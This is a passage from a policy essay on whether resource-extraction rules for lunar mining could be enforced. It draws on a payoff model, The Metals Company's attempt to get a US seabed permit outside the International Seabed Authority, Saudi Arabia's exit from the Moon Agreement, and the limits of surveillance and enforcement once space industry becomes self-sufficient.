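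Fast growth in the gains from mining can help the rules hold. If the mines stay the same size, an impatient government with a *d* of 0.3 breaks the rules, because breaking them is worth 5.4 units and keeping them is worth 4.3. If every number in the table doubles each year, the same government keeps the rules, because it has more to lose later. Keeping them is then worth 7.5 units and breaking them 6.5. The effect disappears when growth stops or the ice runs out.

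The doubling also stops restraining the government if B responds slowly. If B needs two years to discover the breach and react, the same government gets 8.9 units from breaking the rules.

The rules are least likely to hold when breaking them first brings a large gain. For example, A might break them to occupy the only sunlit rim and still do well every year after B retaliates.

| A's value in each year after the breach | Lowest *d* at which A keeps the rules, without growth |
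|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 or more | No value is high enough |

A rule about ice, which many craters may hold, therefore has better prospects than a rule about rims.

Leaving lawfully is different from cheating. If a treaty requires a year's notice, a state that complies still gets 3 that year, and then whatever it can earn outside the treaty. It gains by leaving only if it expects to earn more than 3 a year. A notice period removes the gain from leaving without warning, but it cannot keep in the treaty a state that would be permanently better off alone.

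### The Metals Company's two routes to the seabed

Deep-sea mining is the closest current test of whether such rules would hold. The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority. Nauru sponsors one, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other, Tonga Offshore Mining. In March 2025 TMC announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would ask the United States for permission to mine.

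President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 on 24 April 2025. It directed federal agencies to speed up seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The relevant law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issue exploration licences, which cover surveys and test mining, and commercial recovery permits. For decades hardly anyone used it. In July 2026 NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed two exploration licences, both from 1984 and held by Lockheed Martin, and no recovery permits.

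NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company with enough survey data could apply for a licence and a permit together. TMC USA applied for both, and raised the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. It estimated that the larger area holds 619 million tonnes of wet nodules, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA determines TMC USA’s consolidated deep seabed mining application* (2026). In August, NOAA announced that the application contained all the required information, opened 60 days of public comment and scheduled a hearing for 13 October, according to its *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026).

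That announcement was not an approval. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that TMC said on 9 November it expected a decision by mid-December, and that its shares rose 13% that morning. TMC was still waiting at the start of December, so Mathlouthi was premature in writing in October that the United States had begun to license commercial recovery.

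A separate TMC application, for exploration only, has advanced further in the process. It covers about 122,000 square kilometres, and NOAA certified it in May, as *The Metals Company’s seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reported. Two conservation groups sued in September, arguing that NOAA had withheld the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

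The exploration leases that the administration awarded in November do not challenge the Seabed Authority, because they cover federal waters, where the United States has rights to the minerals. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres.

### How the Seabed Authority responded

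Leticia Carvalho, the authority's secretary-general, warned in March 2025 that unilateral mining would violate international law. That July the authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. Terra Daily reported that TMC could lose its exploration contracts as a result.

The inquiry has moved slowly. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors asking about possible breaches. All replied that they had nothing to report, and two called the request unlawful, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). TMC's two subsidiaries then brought cases against the authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international tribunal for the law of the sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases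 brought there.

On 18 July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the authority to explain its procedures to the two companies. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that TMC USA was seeking American permits for the same areas. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) states that the extension does not prejudge the inquiry. The decision gives the contractors until the end of the Council's second meeting of 2027 to answer questions, about two years after the inquiry began.

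The Council had a reasonable legal case for the extension, because its experts had found that NORI met the renewal criteria and nobody had yet proved a breach. But TMC has been able to stay in the treaty system while it seeks a permit outside it. In the payoff model, this counts as a response time of at least two years.

Other states have mostly just made statements. Russia, China and the African group objected that applications outside the treaty overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the authority had reserved for its own mining company. Members also discussed asking the chamber whether they must refuse to recognise rights to minerals recovered outside the treaty. Russia supported the request and China supported it in principle, but many others wanted to rework the questions, and members put off the decision.

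Some treaty members also stand to gain from mining outside the system. Greenpeace International, which campaigns for a moratorium, says that NORI will pay Nauru if TMC USA mines with an American permit. It also points out that TMC USA depends on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for ships and equipment. Both countries belong to the treaty, so they could act against Allseas without a new decision by the authority. That might be quicker than an inquiry, but each government would have to penalise a domestic company to protect a common rule.

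The Council noted that many contractors that stay inside the system have slowed their exploration and blame the lack of a mining code. Because the authority cannot yet offer a mining licence, it has little to take away from a company that can get one elsewhere.

### What carries over to space

The United States never joined the law of the sea convention, so it argues that the seabed authority's rules do not apply to it. But it is a party to the Outer Space Treaty, and is bound by the treaty's articles on appropriation, supervision of companies and harmful interference. It would have to give a year's notice to leave. A dispute over lunar mining would therefore be about what the treaty means. The United States has consistently said that the treaty allows extraction, which makes it easier to mine without admitting a breach.

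A state that stays outside a treaty still has some duties. Mathlouthi argues that customary law obliges the United States to prevent pollution from seabed mining and assess its effects beforehand, and that licensing mining unilaterally concentrates responsibility on the licensing state. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes that responsibility explicit for activities in space.

Company behaviour probably carries over best to space. A lunar miner could register in an international system for the priority it offers, then use a subsidiary to seek a second licence from a more generous government. A space treaty should therefore apply its limits to the whole corporate group and automatically cancel a registration if any part of the group applies elsewhere for the same site. Automatic cancellation would also shorten the response time.

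Old national laws matter too. The 1980 act looked irrelevant for decades until one executive order revived it. The 2015 American law on space mining could become important just as quickly.

Physical control is much weaker in space, because a lunar mine need not send a ship into port or ore to a smelter.

### Saudi Arabia leaves the Moon Agreement

Saudi Arabia became the first state to leave one of the five UN space treaties when its withdrawal from the Moon Agreement took effect in January 2024. It had given notice less than six months after signing the Artemis Accords and did not state its reasons, as McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes.

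Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, infers that the Saudi government wanted the freedom to pass its own mining law and feared losing ground to the United Arab Emirates, which already had one. This is plausible, given the regulations the Saudi government has since drafted. But signing the Artemis Accords did not force any country to leave the Moon Agreement, since Australia belongs to both and has told the UN committee that they are compatible.

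The exit fits the model of lawful withdrawal. Saudi Arabia had no lunar mine, so it gained nothing in the notice year. It also gave up very little, because the agreement had never produced the regime that was supposed to share out the benefits. Members have few reasons to stay in an agreement that gives them so little. The McGill commentary cites the conclusion, in a declassified American memorandum from 1971, that the Soviet Union had proposed the treaty "largely as a time consumer" for the UN committee.

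Listner thought Australia and Mexico might both take the Saudi exit as an opportunity to leave, and the commentary predicted that losing either would be fatal to the agreement. Neither had given notice by mid-2026, and Colombia joined in 2024. The Saudi exit did not start a rush of withdrawals, but none of the parties was about to mine.

### Ways to enforce a rule

The table summarises how strong each means of enforcement would be at three stages. The ratings are judgements, and the last column assumes that factories in space make nearly everything they need.

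| Means of enforcement | Before extraction | Once a mine is profitable | Once industry in space supplies itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch licences | Strong | Moderate, through spare parts and expansion | Weak, unless it still imports chips |
| Operating licences | Strong, if the home government wants to enforce them | Moderate, through fines and assets on Earth | Depends on the owner's ties to Earth |
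| Refusal to recognise title | Moderate, by deterring lenders | Moderate, by deterring foreign buyers | Weak |
| Access to markets | Weak, since there is nothing to sell | Strong, if the customers are abroad | Weak |
| Insurance and finance | Strong for small firms | Weak, once profits pay for growth | Very weak |
| Reciprocal suspension | Weak | Strong between neighbours | Strong only between rivals of similar size |

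Licences are the most direct tool, because a government can refuse to let a mission leave Earth. It can also deny launches to foreign companies that need its rockets. American regulators review payloads and can block a launch that conflicts with the country's foreign policy or international obligations. After landing, the home government can still fine the company, seize its property on Earth or prosecute its managers. Enforcement therefore depends on governments that may want the mine to succeed. The United States is unlikely to ground a SpaceX lander just because China objects to its destination.

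Refusing to recognise title works through courts and lenders. If a country's courts treated ice from a forbidden site as unlawfully taken, a buyer there might have to give it up. Lenders would charge more or refuse to lend. But this would not deter a miner selling to its own government or to another part of the same company.

Restricting market access becomes a powerful way to enforce the rules once a miner has foreign customers. The restrictions on satellite services suggested earlier as an alternative to Montreal-style trade bans could work through radio licensing. A company that sells internet access or computing from satellites generally needs permission to use radio frequencies in each country it serves, so a group of large economies could withhold that permission from satellites built with forbidden material. Those countries would first have to prove where the aluminium in the satellites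 came from.

Insurers and lenders can stop a small company early on. The United States requires launch companies to insure against damage to others or show that they can pay for it, and a lender to a mine will usually want the equipment insured. But a very rich company or a state can finance and insure itself.

In reciprocal suspension, states stop honouring the rights of a state that has broken the rules. If state A ignores the limits, state B no longer has to respect A's priority right or keep out of its closed area. This needs no court or customs officer, and the penalty grows with the size of A's mine. But only states able to reach the Moon can use it, and two operators that stop giving each other notice may collide. Drafters should limit suspension to priority and exclusion rights, and keep the duties on safety and rescue in force. They should also ensure that suspension cannot affect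 the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

### What can others see?

An operator that breaks a rule unnoticed faces no penalty. Radar and telescopes on Earth can track launches, and antennas can pick up a spacecraft's radio signals, but they reveal much less about work on the surface. Even the Hubble telescope cannot make out anything on the Moon much smaller than about 90 metres, and the far side is never visible from Earth.

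Cameras in lunar orbit are far better. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph details about half a metre across, enough to show the tracks Apollo astronauts left. ShadowCam, an American camera on South Korea's Danuri orbiter, uses faint reflected light to photograph the floors of permanently shadowed craters at under two metres per pixel. Repeated passes would reveal a new lander, road or pit. They could also show whether a state had closed off more ground than it had registered, if equipment marked the boundary or if rovers turned back there.

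Output is harder to measure. If an orbiter finds a new pit 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 2 metres deep, the miner has dug up about 16,000 tonnes of soil. When NASA crashed a rocket stage into a polar crater in 2009, the debris contained about 5.6% water by mass, give or take 2.9 percentage points. Within that range, the pit could have yielded from about 430 to 1,360 tonnes of ice. A miner could also heat the ground under a cover and collect the vapour, which would leave no pit. Limits on area would therefore be easier to enforce than limits on tonnage.

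Mining would be harder to monitor on asteroids. Observers could track a mining craft's departure and any cargo it brought back to Earth, but telescopes on Earth could not show what it was doing at a distant asteroid.

States could fill some of the gaps by visiting each other's sites. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But only a state that can get there can use this right, the host may delay a visit for safety reasons, and it is unclear whether a robot counts as a representative. A new agreement could settle that last point and let inspectors fit sealed meters to processing plants. Meters would give much better figures for ice than photographs, as long as the operator had declared every plant.

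### What if industry in space no longer needs Earth?

An industrial explosion could eventually produce lunar factories that make their own robots, power stations and fuel. Most of the enforcement methods above work by withholding something the miner needs, and these factories would need very little from anyone else.

Self-sufficiency would probably come in stages. SpaceX's planned lunar factories would still need chips from Earth, and chips may be among the last parts anyone can make on the Moon. An embargo on chips could therefore be surprisingly effective against a fast-growing industry. If a factory's need for chips doubled every year, a stockpile that would last three years at the present rate would run out in less than 20 months. The factory would then stop expanding, but machines already at work would continue until they wore out. The embargo would need the cooperation of every country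 that makes suitable chips or could launch them, and it would stop working once the Moon had its own chip plant.

Market bans and refusal of title would no longer constrain an owner that had stopped selling to Earth. A commercial company has good reason to keep selling, because its factories earn no money without customers. It would be harder to constrain an owner that wants the industry for its own use and would not mind losing customers, such as a government seeking military power or a company using all its computers to run its own AI.

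A home government would still have authority over a company's people and property on Earth. While the company still needed a licence, the government could also make it a condition that every machine have a remote shutdown system and send live data. These conditions could still work after the company stopped needing launches, but only if machines built on the Moon carried the same controls. Inspectors would have to check that, because a factory able to copy its robots could just as easily make them without the shutdown system. The system also wouldn't help if the government itself wanted to break the rules, because the government would choose not to use it.

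Other governments would then have to rely on reciprocal suspension and on their wider relations with it, such as trade, alliances and military deterrence. Two states with self-supplying industries could still block each other's sites, jam each other's signals and cover each other's solar panels with dust. If the industries were of similar size, both states would have reason to keep the rules. But if A's industry were many times larger than B's, B's retaliation would hardly affect A. A could expect at least as much each year after a breach as before it, so compliance would not be the better choice however much A valued future income.
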